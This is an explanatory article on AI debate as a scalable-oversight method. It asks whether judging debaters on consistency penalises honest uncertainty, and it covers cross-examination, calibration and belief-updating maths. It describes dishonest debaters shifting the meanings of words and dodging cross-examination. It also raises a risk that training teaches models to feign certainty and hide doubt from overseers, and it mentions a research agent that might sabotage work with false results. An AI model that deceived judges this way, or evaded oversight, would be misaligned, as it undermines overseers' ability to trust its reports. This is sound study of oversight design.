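# Does judging AI debaters on consistency penalise honest uncertainty?

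## What is AI debate, and what does honesty require of a debater who is unsure?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

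The proposal addresses tasks that a person can neither do nor grade. For example, if an AI system writes a proof of several thousand pages, the proof can contain a flaw that no unaided reader will find. A second, equally capable system can look for the flaw and point it out.

### How a debate works

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

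Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but learns these facts because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case.

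The method rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A counting problem shows why this might hold. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob points it out. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob again points out a false count, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalise the argument to PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The general argument assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which count is false, but real debaters often will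 not know.

Some researchers study debate as a way of settling one question for one person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries helped human judges, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

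The 2018 proposal, however, was about training. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the debaters so that they win more often. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a debate gives a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model than the answer alone or a single advocate does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched a safety argument that relies on using debate to train an AI agent to be honest. The agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results.

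Wrongly penalising honest doubt has different effects in the two uses. In a single debate, a judge who marks down a debater for expressing honest doubt leaves one person with a bad answer. If judges do this throughout training, the debater may learn to stop expressing doubt, even in answers that no opponent challenges.

### What honesty asks of a debater who is unsure

An honest debater reports what it believes, including how sure it is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano), which describes debates between people standing in for AI systems, concludes that debaters must be able to state probabilities when they are uncertain. These probabilities are useful to a judge only if they are meaningful, and the usual test of that is calibration. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a reasoner as calibrated if the things it expects with probability p happen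 about a proportion p of the time.

If a calibrated debater holds ten unrelated claims with 70% confidence each, it should expect about seven to be true. The count varies by chance, so exactly seven are true in only about 27% of such batches, though between five and nine are true in about 92%. The debater did not lie about the three or so claims that turn out false, because its stated confidence implied that roughly that many would. But assessing calibration requires many claims with known answers, and a judge who sees one debate sees only one claim. If the debater held that claim at 70% and it proves false, the judge cannot tell whether the debater was well calibrated or careless.

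A debater can also be honest but badly calibrated, if it is overconfident and reports that confidence faithfully. Current models vary a good deal in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released in 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions, and graded their stated confidence with a scoring rule under which truthful reporting gives the best expected score. Five models did worse than a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence.

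Some questions are too hard for both debaters. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can defend the admission. Otherwise, a debater could win every debate by insisting that nobody can know the answer. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each one. An opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

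Uncertainty can be about facts or about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we have not seen. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not witness, we are uncertain about a fact, and thinking will not settle it; someone has to look at the coin. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, we need no more information about the outside world, but we have not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

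ConfidenceBench contains questions of both sorts. One asks for a decimal digit of a square root, multiplied by another square root and rounded. Another asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on a particular day. Nearly all the models got the arithmetic right and with sensible confidence. On unknowable questions like the kiosk one, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that.

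Logical uncertainty matters for debate because it means that thinking alone should change a reasoner's mind. A debater can begin a debate 70% confident in a claim, work through two more steps while its opponent is talking, and end at 30%. No one has produced new evidence, and the judge has seen nothing that would explain the change.

Some theoretical versions of debate require debaters to state probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates one such version from earlier work. A debater goes through a long computation and states, at each step, the probability that the next digit will be a 1 rather than a 0. If its opponent disputes a probability, the judge draws many fresh samples of that step and compares their average with the stated probability. The first debater loses if the gap exceeds a fixed tolerance. A debater can therefore say 60% and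 win if 60% is about right. The check works for random steps, such as asking a person a question when their answer may vary, because the judge can repeat the step and count the results. It is less help with a digit of π, which comes out the same every time.

### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least three different demands on a debater.

Consistency over time means giving the same answer late in a debate as early in it. There are good reasons to want this. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models directly on consistency, and one of their main examples is sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer because the person asking has revealed an opinion, without learning anything about the question. But a model can also change its answer because it has learned something through further reasoning, and the transcript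 can be the same in both cases.

Consistency across copies means that several copies of the same debater, questioned separately, give the same answer. Debate rules use it in cross-examination, where a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent that has not seen the later debate. If the answers differ, that can count as a sign of deceit. Outside debate, researchers treat disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of uncertainty. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and uses their spread to measure uncertainty.

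Finally, coherence means that stated probabilities fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to about 1. A debater that gives a claim 70% and its negation 40% fails this check. If it paid 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is false, it would spend $1.10 and be certain to get back only $1. No debater with limited time can be completely coherent, however. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, every truth of arithmetic implies that it is, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

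A debater that declares a falsehood certain, and repeats this whenever anyone asks, can pass all three tests. Its answer never changes, its copies agree, and the probabilities it gives the claim and its negation, 100% and 0%, sum to 100%. The tests compare a debater's statements with one another, not with the facts. Pres and colleagues regard this as an advantage because one can often run such checks without knowing the right answers. But they also pair consistency with a separate objective, tied to correct answers or outside rewards, to rule out trivial solutions. A debate usually has a judge because the correct answers aren't available.

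### The worry and what it depends on

Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether a program can crash when a user submits an empty form, and the judge cannot read code. The first debater has said flatly that it cannot. The second asks whether the payment routine ever runs on unchecked input, yes or no. The first debater might hedge by saying, "Probably not. I have traced most of the routes to it, and I would say 80%." It might revise its claim by saying, "I assumed it never did. I have now traced one more route, and I think it can." Or it might evade the question by saying, "That depends on what you count as a check, since the input goes through several stages." To the judge, these replies look much the same, and all of them sound worse than a bare "No, never." In each case, the debater made a firm claim and then, when asked a plain question, did not give the "no" needed to support it.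 The judge cannot check whether there really is another route or whether the stages matter.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes something close to this in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked what would follow if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding another question. Someone who was honestly confused could have written the same reply. Barnes and colleagues accept that honest debaters will also say ambiguous things, so a judge cannot simply rule against ambiguity.

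The strongest form of the worry is that judging on consistency penalises the honest debaters it was meant to protect more than it penalises liars. A judge who cannot check the substance of an argument checks whether it is consistent. An honest debater says what it believes, and on a hard question its beliefs are partial and shift as it reasons. Its statements therefore come with qualifications, change between rounds and differ between copies of the debater, while a liar can choose one story and keep to it. Because verdicts become rewards, training would then teach debaters to claim certainty they do not have, especially on the difficult questions for which people wanted debate. Transcripts would also look tidier as training went on, so people might mistake the damage for progress.

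"Honest debater" and "liar" here refer to two strategies that the same system could use. No rule in the 2018 proposal forces a debater to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer, so it matters which strategy the rewards favour. The worry that judging debaters on consistency penalises honest uncertainty is justified only if four things are true.

1. The honest debater must produce inconsistency that the judge can see. Doubt alone does not do this. A debater that says 70% at the start, at the end and in every copy is unsure and entirely consistent. Trouble begins when the rules demand a yes or a no, or when further reasoning moves the number.

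2. The liar must avoid inconsistency, or at least show less of it. If honest debaters contradicted themselves in 20% of debates and liars in 30%, punishing contradiction would still favour honesty. Irving and colleagues expect lies to run into trouble. In their example, a liar who has called a cat's green eye a blade of grass must then explain why there is no green above or below it. The evidence from language models is mixed: *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that models persuaded better when they defended what they believed, yet the arguments they made against their beliefs received higher ratings for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance.

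3. The judge must hold the inconsistency against the honest debater. Judges are certainly fallible. In the experiments of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the human judges who reported the highest confidence in their verdicts were right less than half the time. That result concerns the judges' own certainty, though, and how they treat a debater's hedge is a separate matter.

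4. Training must pass the punishment on. A lost debate changes a debater only if losing goes with hedging often enough for the learning algorithm to pick it up, and the lesson depends on whether the reward is a bare win or loss or a score for accurate probabilities. Overstating its confidence is also only one way for a debater to adapt. It could make narrower claims, or finish more of its reasoning before it commits to an answer, and either change would reduce contradictions without any loss of honesty.

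## Why do debate protocols treat inconsistency as a sign of lying?

Researchers began checking debaters for consistency because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in the human debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a physics question, while the other defended a worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

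At first the debaters wrote freely, in messages of up to 350 characters. This format was unreliable even with able judges who spent about an hour on a debate, because the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions and keep repeating the most persuasive part of their case. The team then made debaters break each argument into a few short claims. Each new round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, so the debate narrowed to a point small enough for a judge to settle. This works only if a claim keeps the same meaning from round to round, and claims were often too vague for that because a whole argument had to fit in 250 characters.

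### The iceberg's displacement

One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. Although the argument sounds reasonable, it needs "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the trapped air together at one point and the ice alone at another.

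Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the bubble is a 100-litre pocket below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so 900 litres of the iceberg are under water, made up of 800 litres of ice and 100 litres of air. When the air escapes, water fills the pocket and the ice settles until 900 litres of ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces 900 litres instead of 800, but the ice and air together already displaced 900 litres, so the water level stays the same.

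If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest one can reply that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which makes the claim true. If the honest debater instead disputes that an increase would make the tub overflow, the dishonest one can say that it meant the ice and air together, which makes that step sound. A judge who focuses on the final round may not notice that the two defences conflict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, pretends to have made a more modest one.

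The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. This worked only sometimes in the 2019 debates, because the explanation takes up space and the judge has to keep two parts of the argument in mind. Volume and displacement are fairly familiar ideas, and the team expected the problem to be worse with concepts that were new to the judge.

### Questioning a saved copy

The honest debater needs the liar to define the phrase before the liar knows which definition will be useful. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes recalled that she first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. She gave this up because an opponent can take an argument in too many directions. A conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, led to cross-examination.

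1. The examiner picks something that the opponent wrote earlier, such as the claim about displacement, and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote that claim, receives the question. With a language model, this can mean running the same model on the transcript up to that point and no further.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It does not know what has happened in the debate since, or what the examiner hopes to prove.
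4. The examiner can ask the question a moderate number of times, for example ten.
5. The examiner chooses which answer to show the judge and quotes it as part of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what the examiner quotes. In effect, a statement means whatever the debater who wrote it would have said it meant right after writing it.

In a simple example from the team's write-up, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar counts three up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a saved copy of the liar whether "between" includes 5 itself. If it does, each count is correct, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it does not, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. Either answer shows the honest debater which part of the argument to attack.

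In the iceberg debate, the honest debater exposes the flaw in the liar's argument by making the liar commit to a meaning. The honest debater asks the liar's copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If they usually say only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to an overflowing tub. If they usually say both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

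The liar could instead avoid committing to one meaning. Suppose each copy picks one of the two meanings at random, with equal chances. The chance that all ten answers match the meaning the liar is using in the current round is then 1 in 1,024, so the examiner will almost certainly get an answer that contradicts the liar and can show it to the judge. Debate protocols treat inconsistency as a sign of lying because a liar with a flawed argument needs a phrase to mean different things at different moments, whereas an honest debater who knows what it meant can give the same answer every time.

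A liar might also refuse to answer, or say that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge the evasive reply. They add that a debater who will not say whether a claim is true should not be allowed to rely on it later. This need not hurt a debater that is honestly unsure. If its copies all say a claim is 70% likely, it can still rely on the claim as 70% likely, but it cannot treat the claim as settled.

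In complexity theory, cross-examination extends what a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. No judge could read such a solution, but a liar that answers questions about it consistently has in effect committed to every part of it, so the honest debater can lead the judge to a false step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result, like the one from 2018, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Such debaters have no logical uncertainty, so the theory leaves out the doubt that would lead an honest debater to change its mind after more thought.

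The practical evidence from 2019 is thin. Barnes and colleagues said cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, but thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They also expected odd behaviour in training, because a liar's copies have to agree with one another while staying unpredictable to the opponent. The opponent is a copy of the same model, so it can work out any rule they use to coordinate. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between pairs of identical players, where partners must make the same move but share no information that the other pair lacks. They thought this game had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that neither side would want to change.

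### A version for human teams of two

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes to use in human debates. One relies on good faith and replays the debate from an earlier round when an answer is surprising. The other uses teams of two.

Suppose Carol is debating Dan, while Carol's partner Carl and Dan's partner Dora wait outside the room. Carol and Dan can write notes on what they mean, which they can both read but the judge cannot. If Carol suspects that Dan has answered a question about an earlier statement in whatever way suits him now, she can challenge him. Dora then reads the debate and the notes only up to that statement, and answers the same question. Carl reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who wrote which, and guesses which answer is Dora's. If he is right, Carol's team wins the debate. If Dan has been adjusting his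 answers to later events, his answer should differ from Dora's in a predictable way.

The team had not tested this version, and readers who commented on the write-up soon found problems. Carl will be right half the time by luck, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge even if the other side has done nothing wrong. One reader suggested restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions and letting Carol win whenever Dan and Dora disagree, but then pointed out that Carol could ask a question so obscure that Dan and Dora would probably disagree even if both were honest.

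The original design better handles the case where Dan and Dora disagree only because the question is hard. Carl cannot tell from their answers which of them had seen the later debate, so he can only guess. Under the yes-or-no rule, they would lose the debate for the same disagreement. Cross-examination with saved copies is closer to the yes-or-no rule, because the examiner can ask ten times and quote the one answer that does not fit. But even the original design could catch an honest Dan who had learned something by thinking during the debate. His answer would then differ from Dora's for a good reason, and Carl might well recognise which answer was his.

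### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

The 2019 rules also cover how judges should interpret a contradiction. Judges should assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If they find compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled them, that debater should lose. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as true.

Barnes and colleagues give a practical reason for treating inconsistency as a sign of lying. A judge who does not understand the subject will find it very hard to weigh one whole case against another, but may find it much easier to spot evidence of a lie. The assumption does not have to be true to be useful. If judges who follow it prefer an honest debater to any dishonest opponent more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, even though those judges may still make poor decisions when both debaters are lying.

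The team noted, however, that both debaters may be partly dishonest early in training, and a judge who looks only for complete honesty may not reward the one that lies less. The learning algorithm would then have little to guide it towards honesty. One reader replied that the more blatant liar will tend to get caught first, which would give some guidance, but that this depends on how far judges reward opponents for pedantry about irrelevant points.

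The instruction also affects how a judge treats doubt. It concerns lying and misleading, and an honest debater can be mistaken without doing either. But a judge who cannot follow the physics may not be able to tell a mistake from a lie. If at least one debater is honest and only one has contradicted itself, the obvious conclusion is that the consistent debater is the honest one.

How safely a judge can infer lying from contradiction depends on how often honest debaters contradict themselves. Suppose exactly one debater is honest, the judge doesn't know which, and liars contradict themselves in 60% of debates. If honest debaters do so in only 2%, and each debater's contradictions are independent of the other's, then when only one debater contradicts itself, that debater is the liar about 99% of the time. If honest debaters contradict themselves in 40% of debates, the figure falls to about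 69%. Contradiction would still be evidence of lying, but a judge who treated it as proof would wrongly condemn the honest debater in nearly a third of such cases. These rates are invented, and the 2019 team did not set out to measure the real ones.

### The argument between Shah and bhauth

In 2024, Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's AI safety team, defended cross-examination in an online exchange with a commenter who writes as bhauth. They were discussing an inventor who shows a non-expert a box that supposedly produces electricity for ever. A sceptic knows that this is impossible but cannot make the non-expert understand the physics. Shah suggested cross-examining the inventor to show that, in other contexts, the inventor would agree that such machines cannot exist.

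The commenter objected that both debaters are the same AI system in different contexts, so whatever is true of one should be true of the other. Shah answered that an honest strategy gives the same answers in every context and only a dishonest one changes them. Penalising inconsistency under cross-examination therefore favours honest debaters, so training should push debaters towards honesty.

In reply, bhauth said that Shah was now training the debater both to convince the judge of its assigned position and to avoid changing its position on sub-arguments. The second objective, bhauth said, was "ill-defined" because it did not specify whether all sub-arguments count equally, whether a debater can merge several into one to reduce the penalty, or what happens when several depend on the same underlying point. Shah pointed to earlier writing on debate and did not address these questions one by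 one.

This objection is stronger against an automatic penalty than against the 2019 rules. Under those rules, a contradiction matters only if a debater quotes it and the judge thinks it bears on the small claim in dispute. But the judge still has to decide whether two answers differ in meaning. One reader of the OpenAI team's write-up gave the example of a debater who says "dog" and a partner who says "canine". Expressions of doubt are harder to compare. If one copy says "probably" and another says "60%", both may be expressing the same level of confidence, but an opponent can still present the two answers as a change of story.

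Shah's argument also rests on the premise that an honest strategy gives consistent answers in every context. This is plausible for the inventor's box, because a debater that knows the physics will always say the same thing. It is less obvious when a debater's belief depends on how much of a problem it has worked through, because its copies may have worked through different amounts and so may answer differently. In the 2021 interview, Barnes told Filan that the theoretical claim covers problems where both debaters know the answer.

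### Questions that the debaters understood

The 2019 trials mostly did not test what happens to an honest debater who is unsure, because the team chose questions that debaters could answer confidently. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with one answer that was clearly correct to anyone who understood the problem. They preferred questions that the debaters understood deeply and were confident about.

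This made sense because the team was looking for the easiest debates that should have worked but did not, so that it could isolate the cause of each failure. If the honest debater had been confused about the physics, the team could not have told whether a wrong verdict came from the confusion or from the rules.

One troublesome question was about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos show clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. An honest debater would have been sure of the answer but unsure of every argument for it. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater can only say that it has seen the evidence and does not know the reason, and they wanted to avoid such questions. They also had problems with questions that turned out to be underspecified,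 where someone could reasonably argue for a different answer. A careful debater might honestly have hedged on those.

The trials therefore provide some evidence that cross-examination helps an honest expert who knows the answer and can explain it. They provide little evidence about how an honest debater would fare if it were 60% sure, or if it had begun with one explanation and come to doubt it. Such cases may be common among AI systems. Barnes told Filan that a model may believe something because a rule of thumb worked throughout its training, without keeping any record of the cases that would justify it. If asked why it holds the belief, the model would be in much the same position as the debaters with the slinky.

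## How can a calibrated debater end up contradicting itself?

A calibrated debater can contradict itself without lying. Its copies may give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, or it may change its mind as it reasons. Its answers may leave out how its beliefs about separate claims depend on one another. An opponent may also ask about something it has no settled view on. Better rules can remove some of these contradictions, but others are part of working out the answer to a hard question.

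### Copies that must answer yes or no

Suppose a debater assigns a claim a 70% probability, and the rules require a yes or a no. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model whose answers match that probability will answer "yes" about 70% of the time. When an examiner asks several saved copies of the model the same question in cross-examination, some may answer "yes" and others "no".

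If each copy independently says "yes" with probability p, two copies disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either one can be the one that says "yes". If the examiner asks n copies, they all say "yes" with probability pⁿ and all say "no" with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Debater's belief in the claim | Chance that two copies disagree | Chance of a contradiction among ten copies |
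|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 42% | 97% |
| 90% | 18% | 65% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 40% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% |

A liar with a memorised answer never contradicts itself on that question. If a judge treated any contradiction as proof of lying, an honest debater that was 95% sure would lose two debates in five because of a single question. If it were only 50% sure, its answers would look just like those of a liar who picks a convenient meaning at random.

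The debater can avoid contradicting itself if the rules let it answer "70%". Every copy then gives the same answer, which matches what the debater believes. If the rules require a yes or a no, each copy can give whichever answer it thinks is more likely, so all ten say "yes". They are also right more often, because a debater that always says "yes" at 70% is right 70% of the time, while one that answers at random in proportion to its belief is right only 58% of the time. Much of the contradiction therefore comes from forcing a yes or no, and from the debater answering at random when it doesn't need to.

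Both solutions have drawbacks. Copies that state probabilities will rarely give exactly the same number. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard the model. Debate rules would need a similar tolerance, or an examiner could present 68% and 72% as a contradiction. Copies that always give the likelier answer hide their doubt, since the judge hears the same "yes" whether the debater is 51% or 99.9% sure. They can also still disagree on close questions, if one copy arrives at 49% and another at 51%.

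The judge could also see all ten answers, instead of only the ones the examiner picks. Seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers would give the judge a fair idea of how sure the debater is.

### Changing one's mind as evidence comes in

A calibrated debater that learns something will sometimes have to reverse its answers, however it words them. If it starts 70% confident that the answer is "yes" on each of many questions and ends up knowing the right answers, it will have moved from "yes" to "no" on about 30% of them.

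In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) calculate how much a Bayesian, a reasoner that revises its probabilities exactly as the laws of probability require, should be expected to change its mind. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the belief's current probability. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals its expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives and however many times the Bayesian updates.

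To prove this, suppose a belief moves from p to q. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian that expected to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so the average value of q is p and the whole expression averages zero.

If a debate will completely settle a question, a debater that starts at 70% should therefore expect movement of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For example, suppose the debater is 70% sure that a program cannot crash. A first check will either raise that to 90%, with probability two-thirds, or lower it to 30%, with probability one-third, and a second check will settle the question.

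| Belief that the program cannot crash | How often this happens | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, then 90%, then 100% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 70%, then 90%, then 0% | 6.7% | 0.85 |
| 70%, then 30%, then 100% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 70%, then 30%, then 0% | 23.3% | 0.25 |

The movement averages 0.21 when each path is weighted by how often it happens. A debater that always gives the likelier answer would reverse itself at least once in 40% of these debates, and twice in 10% of them. If the debate stopped after the first check, some uncertainty would remain, and the expected movement would be only 0.08.

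The proof requires only that the debater cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. So it also covers a debater with logical uncertainty, which changes its mind by thinking, as long as it treats the result of each new piece of reasoning as new evidence. Actual models fall short of this ideal. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work in which researchers resampled language models' predictions and found violations of a related condition.

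An unsure debater should expect to move when relevant evidence arrives, so one that never moves deserves suspicion. Augenblick and Rabin recommend scepticism about anyone who consistently ends up very confident after little movement, but they also show that too little movement on a single question proves almost nothing. Suppose the debater checks 100 routes through the program one at a time, and each safe route raises its confidence by 0.3 percentage points. If every route is safe, which happens 70% of the time, its confidence climbs smoothly from 70% to 100%, with total movement of only 0.0009. The other 30% of the time, it finds a fault and its confidence drops to zero. An honest debater can therefore appear very steady in most of its debates.

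The test also misses some debaters it should catch. A debater that ignores a piece of evidence can still pass, because its beliefs match those of a Bayesian who never saw that evidence. A debater that claims 100% throughout also passes, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero. If its claim was false, it would fail once the true answer was added at the end, because its belief would have to move from 100% to 0%, but the judge in a debate does not have the true answer.

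Too much movement is easier to detect. For a belief that starts at 50% on a question that eventually gets an answer, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. A debater that kept swinging between 80% and 20% would add 0.36 with each swing and pass that limit on the sixth. One or two reversals in a debate are well within what a rational reasoner might do.

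People tend to revise their beliefs too much rather than too little. Among more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found that beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. A penalty for changing one's mind might correct some of that excess. But a judge who looks for unusual amounts of movement will notice a fickle debater long before a stubborn one. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, reasoners that gave too little weight to their existing beliefs updated 2.44 times as much as they should have, while those that gave them too much weight, by a similar margin, updated 0.90 times as much.

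### Claims that depend on one another

A debater can also seem to contradict itself when it is unsure about two claims that cannot both be true. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who argues that A and B are both true, and that together they show that the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater has other reasons to trust its answer, so it is confident that A and B are not both true. It does not know which one is false, so it gives each a 50% chance of being true.

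For example, suppose the honest debater has seen the program crash. Its opponent claims that two routines each catch empty forms, and that a crash is impossible if both work. The honest debater knows that at least one routine is faulty but not which. If it gives each routine a 50% chance of working, a judge who treats the two claims as unrelated will multiply the figures and conclude that there is a 25% chance that both work. But the debater has also said it is certain that the program can crash, so the judge will think it has contradicted itself.

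The three statements are coherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes a rule that the probability of two claims both being true can be no higher than the lower of their individual probabilities and no lower than the sum of those probabilities minus 100%. If each claim has a probability of 50%, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0% to 50%. The judge wrongly assumed that the claims were independent, but the debater did not correct that assumption in its answers.

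Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to have debaters condition their answers on earlier ones. When one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each question assuming that the questioner's own answers to the earlier ones are correct. The honest debater says that the first routine has a 50% chance of working, and that if it does work, the second has a 0% chance. The judge multiplies the two and correctly concludes that there is a 0% chance that both work.

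Conditioning makes the order of the questions matter. If the examiner asks about the second routine first, the honest debater will give it 50%, and will then give the first one 0%. The examiner could quote "50%" from one copy and "0%" from another as two answers about the same routine. Both are correct given what each copy was told to assume, so quoting them is fair only if the examiner includes the assumptions.

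Forcing a yes or no answer makes these cases worse, even when every copy gives the likelier answer. Suppose the debater knows that exactly one of three routines is faulty, and each has a two-thirds chance of working. Every copy says "yes" when asked whether each individual routine works, but "no" when asked whether all three work. The copies agree with one another, but their answers cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes.

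The debater can avoid the contradiction by giving probabilities and conditioning each one on the earlier routines working. It gives 67% for the first routine, 50% for the second if the first works, and 0% for the third if the first two work. This requires the debater to keep track of how its beliefs depend on one another, which language models have often done badly.

### Questions on which the debater has no view

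Sometimes the copies disagree because the debater has never formed a belief about the question. The yes-or-no rule that one reader of the OpenAI team's write-up proposed for human teams is vulnerable to this. An opponent could ask a more sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, and two honest teammates might well give different answers.

More knowledge would not necessarily prevent these contradictions. Another reader gave the example of whether viruses are alive, which is hard to answer because "alive" is vaguely defined. Two honest copies of a debater that know the same biology can answer differently if one thinks of reproduction and the other of metabolism. If two copies have an even chance of disagreeing on each such question, an opponent who asks five unrelated ones has a 97% chance of getting at least one contradiction.

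A third reader pointed out that teammates could avoid contradicting each other by agreeing to answer "yes" to everything, although their answers would then contain no information. The rules could counter this by reversing the question at random, so that one teammate is asked whether an animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. The reader who had proposed the yes-or-no rule replied that the examiner could also word the question so that a "yes" helped the examiner's own argument.

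Under such a convention, an honest debater that says "yes" to a question on which it has no view is claiming a belief it does not hold, so the rule against inconsistency has made it slightly dishonest. It would do better to say that it has no view or that the question is ambiguous, but only if the rules do not count that as a contradiction. The judge can also ignore disagreements that do not affect the disputed claim. This works for the falling tree, but it is harder when the judge does not know the subject well enough to tell which details matter.

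Context removes some of the ambiguity. One reader asked whether an honest debater might appear to contradict itself by using the same symbol for two quantities, such as a number and its square, but thought the surrounding argument would make each use clear.

### Whether coherence goes with accuracy

Forecasting researchers have measured how often AI systems contradict themselves when nobody has asked them to deceive. They want to know whether logical checks can reveal mistakes before the right answers are available. A debate judge also has to look for mistakes without having the right answers.

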